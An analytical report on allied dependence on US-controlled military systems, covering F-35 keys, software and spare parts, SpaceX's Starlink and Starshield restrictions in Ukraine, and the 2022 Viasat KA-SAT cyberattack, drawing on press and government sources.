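The F-35 exchanges data with other aircraft over Link 16, an encrypted radio network, and navigates partly by GPS. A Link 16 terminal needs current cryptographic keys to join a network, and a military GPS receiver needs its own keys to use the encrypted signal. The keys expire, so customers need regular replacements, and the United States controls the supply of GPS keys. A pilot without a valid GPS key could use the open civilian signal, which is easier to jam or fake.

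The Swiss ministry did not discuss keys, but it said that the F-35 can operate effectively without either system and that all Western fighters, including European models, use both. Buying a European jet would therefore not remove this dependency. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, similarly argued that if a country expects the United States to supply targeting, long-range communications, surveillance and munitions in a war, its dependence on mission data and ALIS is not its "main problem."

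### Flight software and the "jailbreak" remark

Lockheed writes the flight software that runs the jet's sensors, displays and weapons. The company's developers and government testers try out each version in flight, and a joint team from the United States, Britain and Australia then tests it under combat-like conditions. That team can delay a release. In February 2024 it halted operational tests of version 30R08, citing critical faults and poor stability, and it allowed only limited testing to resume in October. The program had planned three iterations of this version but needed at least thirteen.

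A software release can also remove combat functions, and one already has. When the computers in the newest jets proved unstable, the program disabled some functions that older F-35s had, so that the jets could be delivered. The JPO, the US armed services and Lockheed knew what was missing and agreed to accept the jets in that condition. By the end of September 2025 the US services had received 158 aircraft with the new computers, none of them ready for combat. A government could in principle restrict an ally's jets in the same way, provided the ally installed the release.

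Losing access to new software versions would cause harm slowly. The last version for jets with the older computers reached the field in May 2022, and its successor still had not arrived by the end of fiscal year 2025, more than three years later, according to DOT&E. American squadrons kept flying throughout that period.

It's less clear how freely a customer can refuse an update. The Swiss ministry says that Switzerland decides whether to upgrade its American-made AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, and that an American team then does the work alongside Swiss staff. The ministry gave no such assurance about the F-35's own software.

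In February 2026, Tuinman raised a more drastic option on a Dutch radio podcast, saying "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," but declined to elaborate. Jailbreaking means removing a maker's restrictions so that a device will run other people's software. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, wrote that Tuinman might have been speaking figuratively. Tuinman also said that the F-35 would remain better than other fighters even without updates.

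Within days, David Cenciotti argued in The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) that the aircraft runs only software it can authenticate, so an owner would need the signing keys, the tools for building and testing the code, and the means of distributing it. He acknowledged that the jet's internal design is classified and that he was reasoning from standard practice in military avionics. His conclusion fits how code signing works, but it doesn't prove that no flaw exists, and he did not claim that the jet was unhackable.

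The Dutch government distanced itself from the remark. In *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders*, Tuinman's successor, Boswijk (2026), described it as a response to a very unlikely and undesirable situation and denied that Tuinman had called for breaking the F-35 agreements. Tuinman had told parliament a year earlier that the Dutch do not maintain such software because the companies charge heavily for it, American law restricts access, and the ministry often lacks the expertise.

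TWZ describes Israel as the only operator to have negotiated a deal to fly its F-35s outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software and carry out the deepest level of maintenance independently. But even Israel has to get spare parts from abroad.

### Spare parts and slow disablement

A jailbroken jet would still need parts, and Trevithick expects that an attempt to jailbreak one could prompt the United States to cut off the supply. F-35 customers draw on a common pool of parts, and the program decided in 2012 that the US government would own any part not installed on an aircraft, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Under that rule, a spare stored at a European base may well belong to the US government. TWZ adds that many electronic units are sealed for export-control reasons and have to go back to designated facilities for repair.

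The United States itself lacks some of the technical data it needs. GAO found that American maintainers cannot repair significant corrosion without contractor support because they lack that data. *Allvin* (Losey, 2025) reports that Air Force officials regret not having secured the data rights. Lockheed therefore has leverage separate from the US government's.

Even with full support, the jets spend much of their time unable to fly missions. The share of time that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Air Force officials attributed the latest drop to scarce parts, corrosion work and new jets with unfinished software. A 2025 Lockheed study identified 48 parts for which suppliers lacked the capacity to meet demand.

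The Swiss government's estimate looks optimistic. VBS's *F-35A* (2023), a defense ministry factsheet, says Switzerland could maintain air sovereignty and training for at least six months with its borders closed and no parts coming in. At the American rate for 2025, about 16 of the 36 jets Switzerland planned to buy could fly some kind of mission on an average day, before any cutoff began. That might be enough to police a small country's airspace for six months if parts stocks were full at the start. Combat would use up parts much faster, and the factsheet's estimate does not cover war.

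In 2019, with the support of other partners, the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying Russian S-400 air defense missiles. Turkey lost jets it had already paid for, and Turkish manufacturers lost their place in the supply chain. The case shows that Washington will use exclusion as a penalty, but it provides no evidence of how a fielded fleet declines afterward, because Turkey had no F-35 squadrons at home.

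Doing the same to a country with a fleet in service would hurt the United States more. Lockheed expects about 600 F-35s in Europe by 2035, and a cutoff would alarm other buyers. The program also depends on foreign companies and maintenance hubs, such as the one at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands. When Dutch members of parliament asked Boswijk how an American cutoff would affect the country, he declined to speculate.

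### What one insider could do

A single employee could not cut off a country's support, because thousands of people supply the parts, repairs and data, and they would carry on unless someone with authority told them to stop. An insider acting alone would have to look for a step that only a few people handle.

The mission data laboratories are one such point. A programmer there could delete a radar from the library or alter its description, and the jet would still start, fly and appear normal until it encountered that radar. The laboratories do test files on real F-35 hardware before release. In ACURL, two thirds of the staff are British or Australian and have strong reason to check their own countries' files. Belgium and Poland have no listed staff at XRL to do the same. The Air Force's public description of the complex mentions no two-person rule.

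A Lockheed developer who hid code in the flight software would have to get it past a long series of tests. But testers mostly look for functions that fail, so code that stayed dormant until a certain date might pass. Lockheed's own checks already miss ordinary faults. In fiscal year 2025 the joint team filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. If Lockheed signed the finished package, the jet would accept the hidden code along with the rest.

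An administrator of ALIS or ODIN could probably act fastest, by blocking a base's access or corrupting its records. This would disrupt maintenance and planning but wouldn't affect jets already in the air. Interfering with the supply of parts would be less conspicuous. GAO reported that contractor procedures gave contractor staff authority to transfer government-owned material, and that contractor guidance permitted distribution before authorization and sometimes without it. The Pentagon can't fully account for its spares, so a deliberately misdirected part might look like an ordinary shortage. One person could delay repairs this way but would struggle to ground a fleet.

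The customer's own personnel carry out the last step of an update. Swiss staff will operate and maintain the Swiss jets, and in general someone at the base has to load a new file or install a new version before it takes effect. This makes it hard to change a whole fleet at once, as a satellite operator can do from its own network. It offers little protection against a bad update, because a ground crew can confirm that a package is authentic but can hardly inspect its contents, and it doesn't help if the supplier sends nothing.

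Most of the checks on content therefore happen in Florida and at Lockheed, and the Air Force would like some of that work to go faster. In December 2024 Colonel Larry Fenner, who commanded the wing that reprograms mission data files, went to a trade show looking for tools to automate key parts of the process. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was "not sold yet" (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*). If the wing buys such tools, fewer people may read each change before it goes out, unless the laboratories keep a human review.

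## Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine: who ordered the restrictions

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, can cut off a Ukrainian drone within minutes by changing a setting on its own network, whereas grounding an ally's F-35s by withholding support would take weeks and the cooperation of many people. The company's Starlink service connects Ukrainian headquarters, artillery units and drone operators through thousands of low-orbiting satellites and terminals the size of a pizza box. More than 50,000 terminals had reached Ukraine by April 2025 (Reuters, 2025). SpaceX sells a military-grade version, Starshield, to governments, mainly the US Department of Defense.

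Restrictions on these services disrupted Ukrainian operations in September 2022 and again in October 2026. Between those dates, SpaceX limited Starlink at Ukraine's own request, and Musk said his company did not control Starshield.

### How a speed cap works

A Starlink satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so the network keeps handing each terminal from one satellite to the next. The network aims its beams at small patches of ground called cells, which requires the approximate location of every terminal. Software can calculate a terminal's speed from two positions taken a few seconds apart (500 meters in ten seconds is 180 km/h) and end the connection if the speed exceeds a limit.

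The details of SpaceX's software aren't public, but a rule of this kind has to specify which terminals it covers, where it applies and how fast they may go. The network refuses service when

terminal ∈ L, position ∈ R and speed > v,

where L is a set of terminals, R is a region and v is the cap. Without the speed condition, the rule becomes a geofence, a boundary that cuts off service by location alone. The Spokesman-Review described SpaceX using geofences along the Ukrainian front in 2023.

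Each restriction in the Ukrainian case is some combination of these settings.

| When | Which terminals | Where | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | At least a hundred | Kherson region, parts of Donetsk and other areas Russia had seized | No service at any speed |
| Early 2026, first step | All | Ukraine | About 75 km/h |
| Early 2026, second step | Any not on an approved list | Ukraine | No service at any speed |
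| October 2026 | Those on Ukraine's Starshield service | Ukraine | About 160 km/h |
| November 2026, by Ukraine's account | Those on Ukraine's Starshield service | The front line and Russian-held territory | A speed cap; SpaceX denies any change |

A speed cap does not affect most users. Soldiers in a trench or a truck stay online, and so does a headquarters. But a drone operator who steers by live video sent over the link must keep the aircraft below the limit or lose control of it.

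The October cap hurt Ukraine most in air defense, where it uses small interceptor drones against Russia's Shahed attack drones. A propeller-driven Shahed cruises at roughly 180 km/h. An interceptor that can't exceed 160 km/h falls 330 meters further behind every minute, so it can hit only a Shahed that is coming toward it. Jet-powered Shaheds are much faster. The cap also keeps Ukraine's strike drones within range of Russian guns for longer. Crossing 100 kilometers of defended territory takes 24 minutes at 250 km/h and more than 37 minutes at 160 km/h.

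A service restriction can therefore disable a weapon while the weapon, the terminal and the satellites are all in working order.

### Kherson, September 2022

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing into the Kherson region. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Musk ordered Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices, to cut coverage in Kherson and other areas that Russia had seized. Nicolls told colleagues, "We have to do this." Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the hexagonal cells containing them went dark on the company's internal map.

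Surveillance drones near the front lost their links, and long-range artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav because of the blackout, although Ukraine later retook the town. A signals specialist remembered an outage of several hours, and a drone expert one of several days. At the time, nobody on the ground knew whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision to cut service.

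Reuters could not establish the exact date or Musk's reasons. The three sources believed he feared that Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons. US officials had shared the same fear with him privately over several weeks, according to a former White House staffer. Still, when Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic, it gave them few explanations, which suggests that it had not approved the shutdown.

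SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. A few months earlier, Musk had written of such a shutoff, "We would never do such a thing." The report is probably right in its main points. Its sources are anonymous, but three of them described the same order, and Ukrainians who used the service described the outage that order would have caused.

On this account, Musk could start the shutdown by himself, and nobody outside SpaceX had to agree. Several people took part, but all of them worked for him. The staff who carried out the order could see on the map which cells they were turning off, so they knew at least where it would take effect. The terminals would have kept working if the staff had not acted. Some employees were shocked, but any objections they raised did not stop the order. The public learned of it only in July 2025.

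### The refusal over Crimea

Many people confuse the Kherson shutdown with a separate episode, reportedly from the same month. In a 2023 biography, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to disable coverage near Crimea, where Ukraine was planning to attack Russian ships at Sevastopol. Musk replied that the regions "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything," as Fortune (2023) reported. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend the service. Isaacson later conceded that his version was flawed.

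Musk's decisions left Ukrainian forces without a connection in both Crimea and Kherson, but only the Kherson decision required his staff to act. Someone had to cut off coverage for units that were fighting there. Crimea already had no coverage, so engineers could comply with Musk's refusal by doing nothing. Even a rule requiring two people to approve every shutdown would not have helped Ukraine in Crimea, because a provider can always decline to add a service.

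SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for certain purposes, including drone attacks. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed an agreement to pay for coverage in Ukraine. The terms are secret, but the research firm Quilty Space values an ongoing agreement at $537 million.

### The limits Ukraine asked for

By early 2026, Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals, although the service is not licensed in Russia, and were mounting them on drones. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX cut off terminals moving faster than about 75 km/h. Trucks and infantry stayed connected, but fast drones lost the link, whether they were Russian or Ukrainian.

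SpaceX then began serving only terminals on an approved list. This let SpaceX tell the two sides apart as long as the list was accurate. A Ukrainian unit that had bought its own terminal and never registered it would lose service, and a captured terminal would keep working until someone removed it from the list.

The approved list also changed the default. Terminals had previously worked until someone blocked them, but a new terminal now did not work until someone added it to the list, much as a nuclear weapon stays inert until its crew enters a code.

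Ukraine and SpaceX both had a part in these limits, since Ukraine knew which terminals were its own and SpaceX could enforce the list. Their cooperation was weaker than multi-party authorization. No public evidence shows a technical control that would have stopped SpaceX from changing the list or the cap without asking Kyiv. The list may even have made Ukraine easier to restrict, because SpaceX could use it to identify Ukraine's terminals and treat them differently. No evidence shows that SpaceX used the list to restrict Ukraine in October.

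### Who controls Starshield

In March 2026 Musk said that Starshield was not under SpaceX's control. If that was true of the service in Ukraine, the United States had removed the weakness exposed at Kherson. In a letter to Musk published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons wrote that the government had bought Starshield partly because the military needed communications under government control.

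Musk's statement is hard to assess because the name Starshield covers two different things. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, including some for missile warning and a spy constellation for the National Reconnaissance Office. In a letter to Musk, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote that the government buys Ukraine's service under contract and that it runs on the commercial Starlink constellation. He distinguished it from the systems that SpaceX describes as "owned and controlled by the U.S. government."

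The government may well operate the satellites it owns, but it contracted for the service in Ukraine, and SpaceX ran the satellites and network that carried the traffic. The government could claim authority over the service, but SpaceX had custody of the settings. Himes argued that using the commercial constellation "in no way" entitled SpaceX to make unilateral changes. His argument concerns whether SpaceX had the authority to make such changes and does not show that it was unable to make them.

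Musk's views also mattered for the commercial service. Kyiv had long sought American approval to use Starlink for strikes deep inside Russia, including against ballistic missile launchers. Three sources told The Kyiv Independent that Musk opposed this, contrary to recent reports (*Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*).

### The cap of October 2026

On the night of October 13–14, 2026, Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones began losing their connections without warning. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer and former defense ministry adviser, was among the first to report it the next morning. Crews had to abort several missions that night, including strike drone flights, according to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026).

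The defense ministry soon said that terminals were working in motion again, but only up to 160 km/h (about 100 mph). Some units had already lost links at 110 to 120 km/h, and President Volodymyr Zelensky later reported failures between 130 and 161 km/h. These differences don't rule out a single cap. If the network measures speed over the ground, a drone flying at 130 km/h with a 30 km/h tailwind reaches the limit, and errors in the reported position would make the cutoff speed vary more.

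Shaheen and Coons wrote that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks on Ukraine while the restrictions lasted. This figure is a poor measure of the harm done by the cap, because the news report they cite counted 2,300 drones and 1,600 bombs in one week, and interceptor drones defend only against the drones. The senators also passed on reports that American personnel in Kyiv had struggled to reach shelters during air raids, and said that congressional staff in Ukraine had seen the effects firsthand.

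The cap came when relations between Washington and Kyiv were strained. Trump wanted Ukraine to stop striking Russian refineries because he blamed the strikes for high energy prices before the midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on October 9, his envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated. Musk was also angry about the strikes, so both men had an apparent motive for the cap.

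### Rival accounts of the order

Within about a day, Musk wrote on X, his social network, that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits on it.

A Reuters report of October 15, carried by The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), seemed to support him. Two US officials and a Western official said the order had come from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. A senior Ukrainian official said Washington had told Kyiv the same thing. The US and Western officials did not specify who had made the decision or who was to implement it. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether someone else there had.

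The next day, the Telegraph published another version, in which Musk had urged Trump to restrict the service, according to the summary in *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine* (Murdoch, 2026).

On October 20 the Wall Street Journal and CBS News both traced the decision to Musk. The Journal's *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine* (Ward, Andrews and Dawsey, 2026) reported that he had ordered the cap, citing US officials and people familiar with the matter. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also cited people familiar with the matter, who said his decision had led to the restrictions.

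The Journal's sources disagreed about when Musk and Trump had discussed the cap. Two said they discussed it after it became public, and one claimed they had also discussed it beforehand. During the uproar, SpaceX representatives called the White House to seek a shared message saying that the company and the administration had coordinated in advance. Officials there were meanwhile informally investigating who had ordered the slowdown.

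Administration officials gave answers that were hard to reconcile. Trump said "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon," the Associated Press reported (Arhirova, 2026). Vice President JD Vance called Musk the head of a private corporation but hinted that he had coordinated with the White House. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Washington had given no order and had not changed or canceled Starshield, and that the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service.

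Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said the decision lay with SpaceX. The h.ua digest *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026) reports his further explanation that Ukraine's terminals had no access to the Starshield package at the time. This is consistent with Hegseth's assurance only if Ukraine had never had the package or SpaceX had taken it away. If Ukraine had never had it, Himes's description of the contract is wrong. If SpaceX had taken it away, that would explain the cap, because terminals moved to an ordinary Starlink plan might have a lower speed limit, but nobody has produced records to confirm this.

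The White House at one point attributed the problem to a "technical malfunction." An internal software problem did take Starlink down worldwide for several hours in July 2025, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it had failed along the entire front. The October disruption, by contrast, affected military service for one country and lasted more than a week.

| Explanation | In its favor | Against it |
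|---|---|---|
| Someone in the White House ordered the cap | Three officials said so, and Kyiv heard the same from Washington | Nobody has named the person or explained how the order reached SpaceX; the White House was itself trying to find out who was responsible |
| Musk decided alone | Sources at two news organizations blamed him; speeds rose after Trump asked him to lift the cap | Some of the sources were US officials, who had reason to shift the blame |
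| Musk acted after talking to someone in the administration | This would account for most of the reporting, including the message to the Pentagon and the Telegraph's account that Musk had urged Trump to restrict the service | Only one of the Journal's sources described a conversation with Trump before the cap; SpaceX stood to gain by sharing responsibility |
| A technical fault | A misapplied setting could explain the first night | A fault is unlikely to hold a cap at a round 100 mph for over a week |

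Musk most likely gave the instruction that SpaceX's staff carried out. Whether someone in the White House asked for it or approved it is still unclear, since Trump has denied only his own involvement. The Reuters sources may have been describing a real message to the Pentagon, or repeating an early assumption that only the government could restrict a service it had bought.

### Lifting the cap

Trump called Musk on Wednesday, October 21, and asked him to lift the restrictions, according to another Wall Street Journal report, *Trump Called Musk and Asked Him to Lift Ukraine Starlink Restrictions* (Ward and Seligman, 2026). By Thursday, US and Ukrainian officials saw higher speeds, though some Ukrainians said the service was not fully back. When asked that day whether he had called Musk, Trump said it made no difference and added, "I guess the bottom line, he put it back."

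Trump's request to the supplier's chief executive is the clearest evidence that the supplier, rather than the Pentagon, had custody. Trump commanded the armed forces that buy the service, and he had reportedly been telling aides all week that he wanted the slowdown reversed. If the Pentagon had been able to change the setting, he could have ordered it to do so.

Ukrainians at the front were slower to see a change. On Friday, October 23, Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said there was no sign that SpaceX had lifted the cap. He attributed slightly higher speeds on some terminals to the company's algorithm or to particular operating conditions. On Saturday, Ukraine's defense ministry announced that the restrictions were over (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, Axios).

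The relief lasted less than three weeks. On November 12 Zelensky reported "significant disruptions" along more than 700 miles of the front and problems in Russian-held areas, which he called systematic speed restrictions. SpaceX told Axios that the claim was "false" and that the company had not changed Ukraine's access. *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026) reports that by the following day the US government had not commented and Zelensky still had no clear explanation. It adds that Ukraine had no real alternative to the two services.

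Both accounts could be partly true. If SpaceX restored full speed in only some areas in October, it could truthfully say in November that it had changed nothing, while units that moved into other areas would meet a restriction that was new to them. Himes wrote on November 20 that he understood SpaceX to have restored "some" of the service, and asked which parts of Ukraine were receiving it.

By December 2 the dispute had shifted to the difference between Starlink and Starshield. Musk was saying that he had restricted only Starlink, while Zelensky said that a cap still applied over occupied territory and kept interceptors from catching jet-powered Shaheds. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) also reported that SpaceX had cited a technical issue to Kyiv and that NATO could not tell who was responsible. Because Ukraine's Starshield service runs on Starlink satellites, a restriction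 on the commercial network could conceivably affect it even if no one changed Starshield's own settings.

### What SpaceX's staff can refuse

The public knows very little about how SpaceX approves a restriction. Shaheen and Coons wrote in November that the company had not explained who authorized the October limits, what contractual basis they had or how far SpaceX could act on its own. The Kherson report is still the best description of the process. It describes Musk giving an order, a senior engineer passing it on and staff complying.

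SpaceX may have internal controls that these accounts omit. It might require two engineers to approve any change that affects a whole region. That rule would help protect against a disgruntled technician or a typing error, but it would do much less against an order from Musk, the chief executive, because both engineers would know that he wanted the change and could fire them. A second approver could restrain Musk only if they came from outside the company.

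American nuclear officers also take their orders from one person at the top, but they may refuse an illegal order. A Starlink engineer has less basis for refusing one, because the contract for Ukraine is secret and the defense secretary said that the provider may restrict service under its terms. An engineer who believed Musk's public statement that the military sets the limits would have had little reason to question a new limit.

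An order to set a speed cap is also easy to obey. In 2022, staff watched coverage cells go dark over a battlefield. In 2026, someone may have only had to change a number that SpaceX had changed earlier that year at Ukraine's request. The change destroyed nothing and could be undone, and whoever made it would never see its victims on screen.

Employees still had some influence, but only afterwards. Reuters could report the Kherson order only because people who knew of it were willing to talk. Their disclosure came nearly three years too late to help the troops at Beryslav, but it gave the senators a precedent to cite in 2026.

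### The inquiries

On October 15, two days after the disruption began, Shaheen and others, including the Republican senator Thom Tillis, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general declined. That left the matter largely to members of Congress, who have sent a series of overlapping requests.

| Date (2026) | Who | Request |
|---|---|---|
| By October 21 | Four senators | SpaceX's records on the reported limits |
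| By October 23 | Senator Richard Blumenthal | A new inquiry into how the slowdown happened |
| By November 5 | Democratic senators | That Musk preserve documents for investigations they were preparing |
| About November 12 | 105 members of Congress | An account from the administration and SpaceX, and full restoration of service |
| November 13 | Shaheen and Coons | Preservation of records, with written answers by November 30 |
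| November 20 | Himes | A meeting with senior SpaceX officials |

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee letter of November 13 is the most detailed. Shaheen and Coons told Musk to keep everything from September 1 onward that concerned Starlink or Starshield in Ukraine, including messages on personal devices and encrypted apps. They listed contracts, network logs, configuration changes and the names of those who authorized or implemented each change. They also asked whether anyone outside SpaceX had directed the restrictions. Shaheen is the committee's ranking member (its senior minority-party member), so she could ask for answers but not issue a subpoena.

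Himes had already run into this limit when his staff requested a briefing several times and, he wrote, received "no substantive response." He warned that he would find it difficult to keep supporting funds for the satellites SpaceX builds for the government until he got satisfactory answers. His warning has some force because SpaceX holds about $22 billion in federal contracts, but the government also needs the company. When Musk threatened in 2025 to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, NASA's lawyers felt they had to examine whether he had given notice of ending the contract. He soon withdrew the threat.

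If SpaceX kept ordinary administrative logs, they should show which account changed the cap, when, and for which terminals. Investigators could use them to establish quickly whether there was a malfunction and whether anything changed in November. The logs would be much less useful for finding out who, if anyone, had spoken to Musk before he gave the order. For that, investigators would need phone records and messages, or testimony from the people involved.

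## The 2022 attack on Viasat: an intruder uses the operator's own commands

SpaceX staff limited Ukraine's terminals, but an outsider can also misuse a satellite operator's controls. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network began to fail in Ukraine and across Europe. An intruder had entered the management network and was sending the modems destructive commands through the channel engineers used for routine work.

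KA-SAT is a broadband satellite that serves Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat bought it from the French operator Eutelsat in April 2021, and Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary in Italy, kept running the ground network during the handover. Ukrainian military and police units used the service, according to contracts cited in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Some military users had bought ordinary commercial subscriptions through local distributors. Viasat officials told Air Force Magazine that the company therefore didn't necessarily know who these customers were.

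### From one login to tens of thousands of modems

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) outlines the attack, and the company's security chief, Mark Colaluca, added details at a conference in August 2023. On February 23, 2022, an intruder targeted a management center in Turin, trying to log in to the virtual private network (VPN) that administrators used to reach the internal network from outside. After several failures, the intruder found a working credential and reached servers that showed how many modems were online. A few hours later, the intruder reached another server, which delivered software updates to the modems, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*.

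At 5:02 a.m. Kyiv time, a flood of malicious traffic from modems inside Ukraine began to push other modems off the network. Viasat and Skylogic staff tried to force the malicious modems offline, but more kept appearing. At about the same time, the number of connected modems started to fall gradually. Then, over 45 minutes starting at about 6:15, a much larger number of modems across Europe dropped off the network and did not try to reconnect.

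The intruder sent the modems what Viasat calls "legitimate, targeted management commands." These overwrote key data in each modem's flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and the modems could no longer join the network.

CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that Colaluca put the loss at 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network. The attack hit most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine, but these belonged to only several thousand customers, so most of the damage was in countries that were not at war.

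How the intruder first got in is still unclear. Viasat blamed a misconfigured VPN appliance in its 2022 report. In 2023 Colaluca said the company did not know how the hackers had gained access, though it had ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw. It had also investigated whether an insider was involved.

### Damage and recovery

In Germany, the wind turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines, which kept generating power. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on the service. The attack also disrupted emergency services in France, according to Raju and Saalman's chapter *Space attacks and cyberattacks in Ukraine* in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

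Viasat largely stabilized the network within hours, but restoring the modems took weeks, and thousands never returned to service. By March 30 it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors, but its officials complained that some distributors were leaving them in warehouses. Enercon replaced hardware at the turbines or switched wind farms to mobile links. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* reports that many of the farms had no backup connection. By April 19, nearly eight weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the affected turbines, according to REVE's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

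Viasat maintains that the damage was not permanent because a factory reset fully restores a modem. But Rob Joyce, the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told Reuters that the modems were "down and down hard" and had to go back to the factory, and the British government quoted Viasat as saying that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired." Company officials largely reconciled these accounts when they told Air Force Magazine that new software could revive any of the terminals, but that Viasat usually delivered it over the satellite link, which many of them could no longer use. Those terminals needed a visit from a technician, and it was often easier to ship a new modem, so whether the damage was permanent would have mattered little to a military unit on the first day of an invasion.

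### Attribution to Russia

On May 10, 2022, the United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) called Russian responsibility "almost certain" and the Ukrainian military the probable main target. *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (2022), by US Secretary of State Blinken, said the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. The EU's declaration, reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), said the attack had facilitated the invasion.

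The governments based these statements on intelligence they did not publish. According to MITRE's *AcidRain* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking tools, Ukraine attributes the destructive software specifically to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. Russia has not claimed responsibility, but the timing and the choice of network make another culprit hard to imagine.

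### How much did Ukraine's army lose?

The loss of KA-SAT did not interrupt the Ukrainian army's coordination, according to Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official. He told the journalist Kim Zetter, in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that landlines were the army's main channel and satellite only a backup. Many journalists and analysts had thought that the army struggled to coordinate its forces, based on Zhora's earlier remark, in March 2022, that the attack was "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war."

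Some of Zetter's readers objected that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, where Russian jamming would have made a satellite backup valuable. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military replied that the military had too few Viasat terminals for their loss to matter much, and that mobile networks had stayed up. Zetter checked a recording of the March press conference and found that Zhora had not specifically mentioned military communications.

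As a wartime official, Zhora had a motive to play down the damage. Still, his later account fits what others have said about the equipment, and no Ukrainian unit has publicly blamed a defeat or delay on KA-SAT. The Carnegie Endowment, in a study of Russian cyber operations, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened communications at the front. The military effect was probably modest and smaller than the attackers had hoped.

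### Two accounts of the destructive software

Viasat's report mentioned no malicious program. A day later, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022), of the security company SentinelOne, argued in *AcidRain* that ordinary commands could hardly have done such damage. They thought the intruder had used the management system to distribute a wiper, a program that destroys stored data. They had found a candidate, which someone in Italy had uploaded to a malware-checking site on March 15, and named it AcidRain. It erases a device's files and storage and then restarts the device. It tries many possible names for the storage instead of going straight to the right one, so its developers either did not know these modems well or wanted a tool they could reuse.

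Viasat then settled most of the dispute by confirming that a destructive program had run on the modems and saying that a legitimate management command had started it.

According to TechTarget's *New 'AcidRain' malware may be connected to Viasat attack*, Viasat still rejected the researchers' description of the incident as a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through a supplier. Viasat's report also said there was no evidence that anyone had used the normal update process. That is hard to reconcile with Colaluca's later account, reported by The Record, that the wiper went out through a server that delivered updates.

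Ruben Santamarta, a Spanish security researcher, obtained two of the modems, one wrecked and one working. He reported in Reversemode's *VIASAT incident* (2022) that the working modem's software let the management system install and run a program without a signature check. Whether the modem verified a complete firmware update depended on its configuration. Santamarta did not claim that the intruder had used the function for installing programs. If the intruder did, a signature check would have made the attack much harder.

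Researchers have also questioned the flood of traffic. Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University told the journalist Andrea Valentino that there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for it, since a wiped modem cannot send anything. But modems that the wiper had not yet reached could still have sent the traffic. In 2023 Colaluca said that Viasat's servers had received over 100,000 requests in five minutes and that such flooding had continued for several weeks. Santamarta suspects that the first flood was a diversion. It kept the engineers busy for more than an hour while modems were already going offline.

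### Custody without authority

The intruder had no authority to command the modems, but a working login gave them control of the system that sent those commands. No Skylogic employee had to approve, relay or knowingly ignore the commands, so nobody had a chance to refuse, as Musk's engineers could have when he reportedly ordered the Kherson shutdown later that year. If an insider did supply the credential, the intruder needed only that one person's help.

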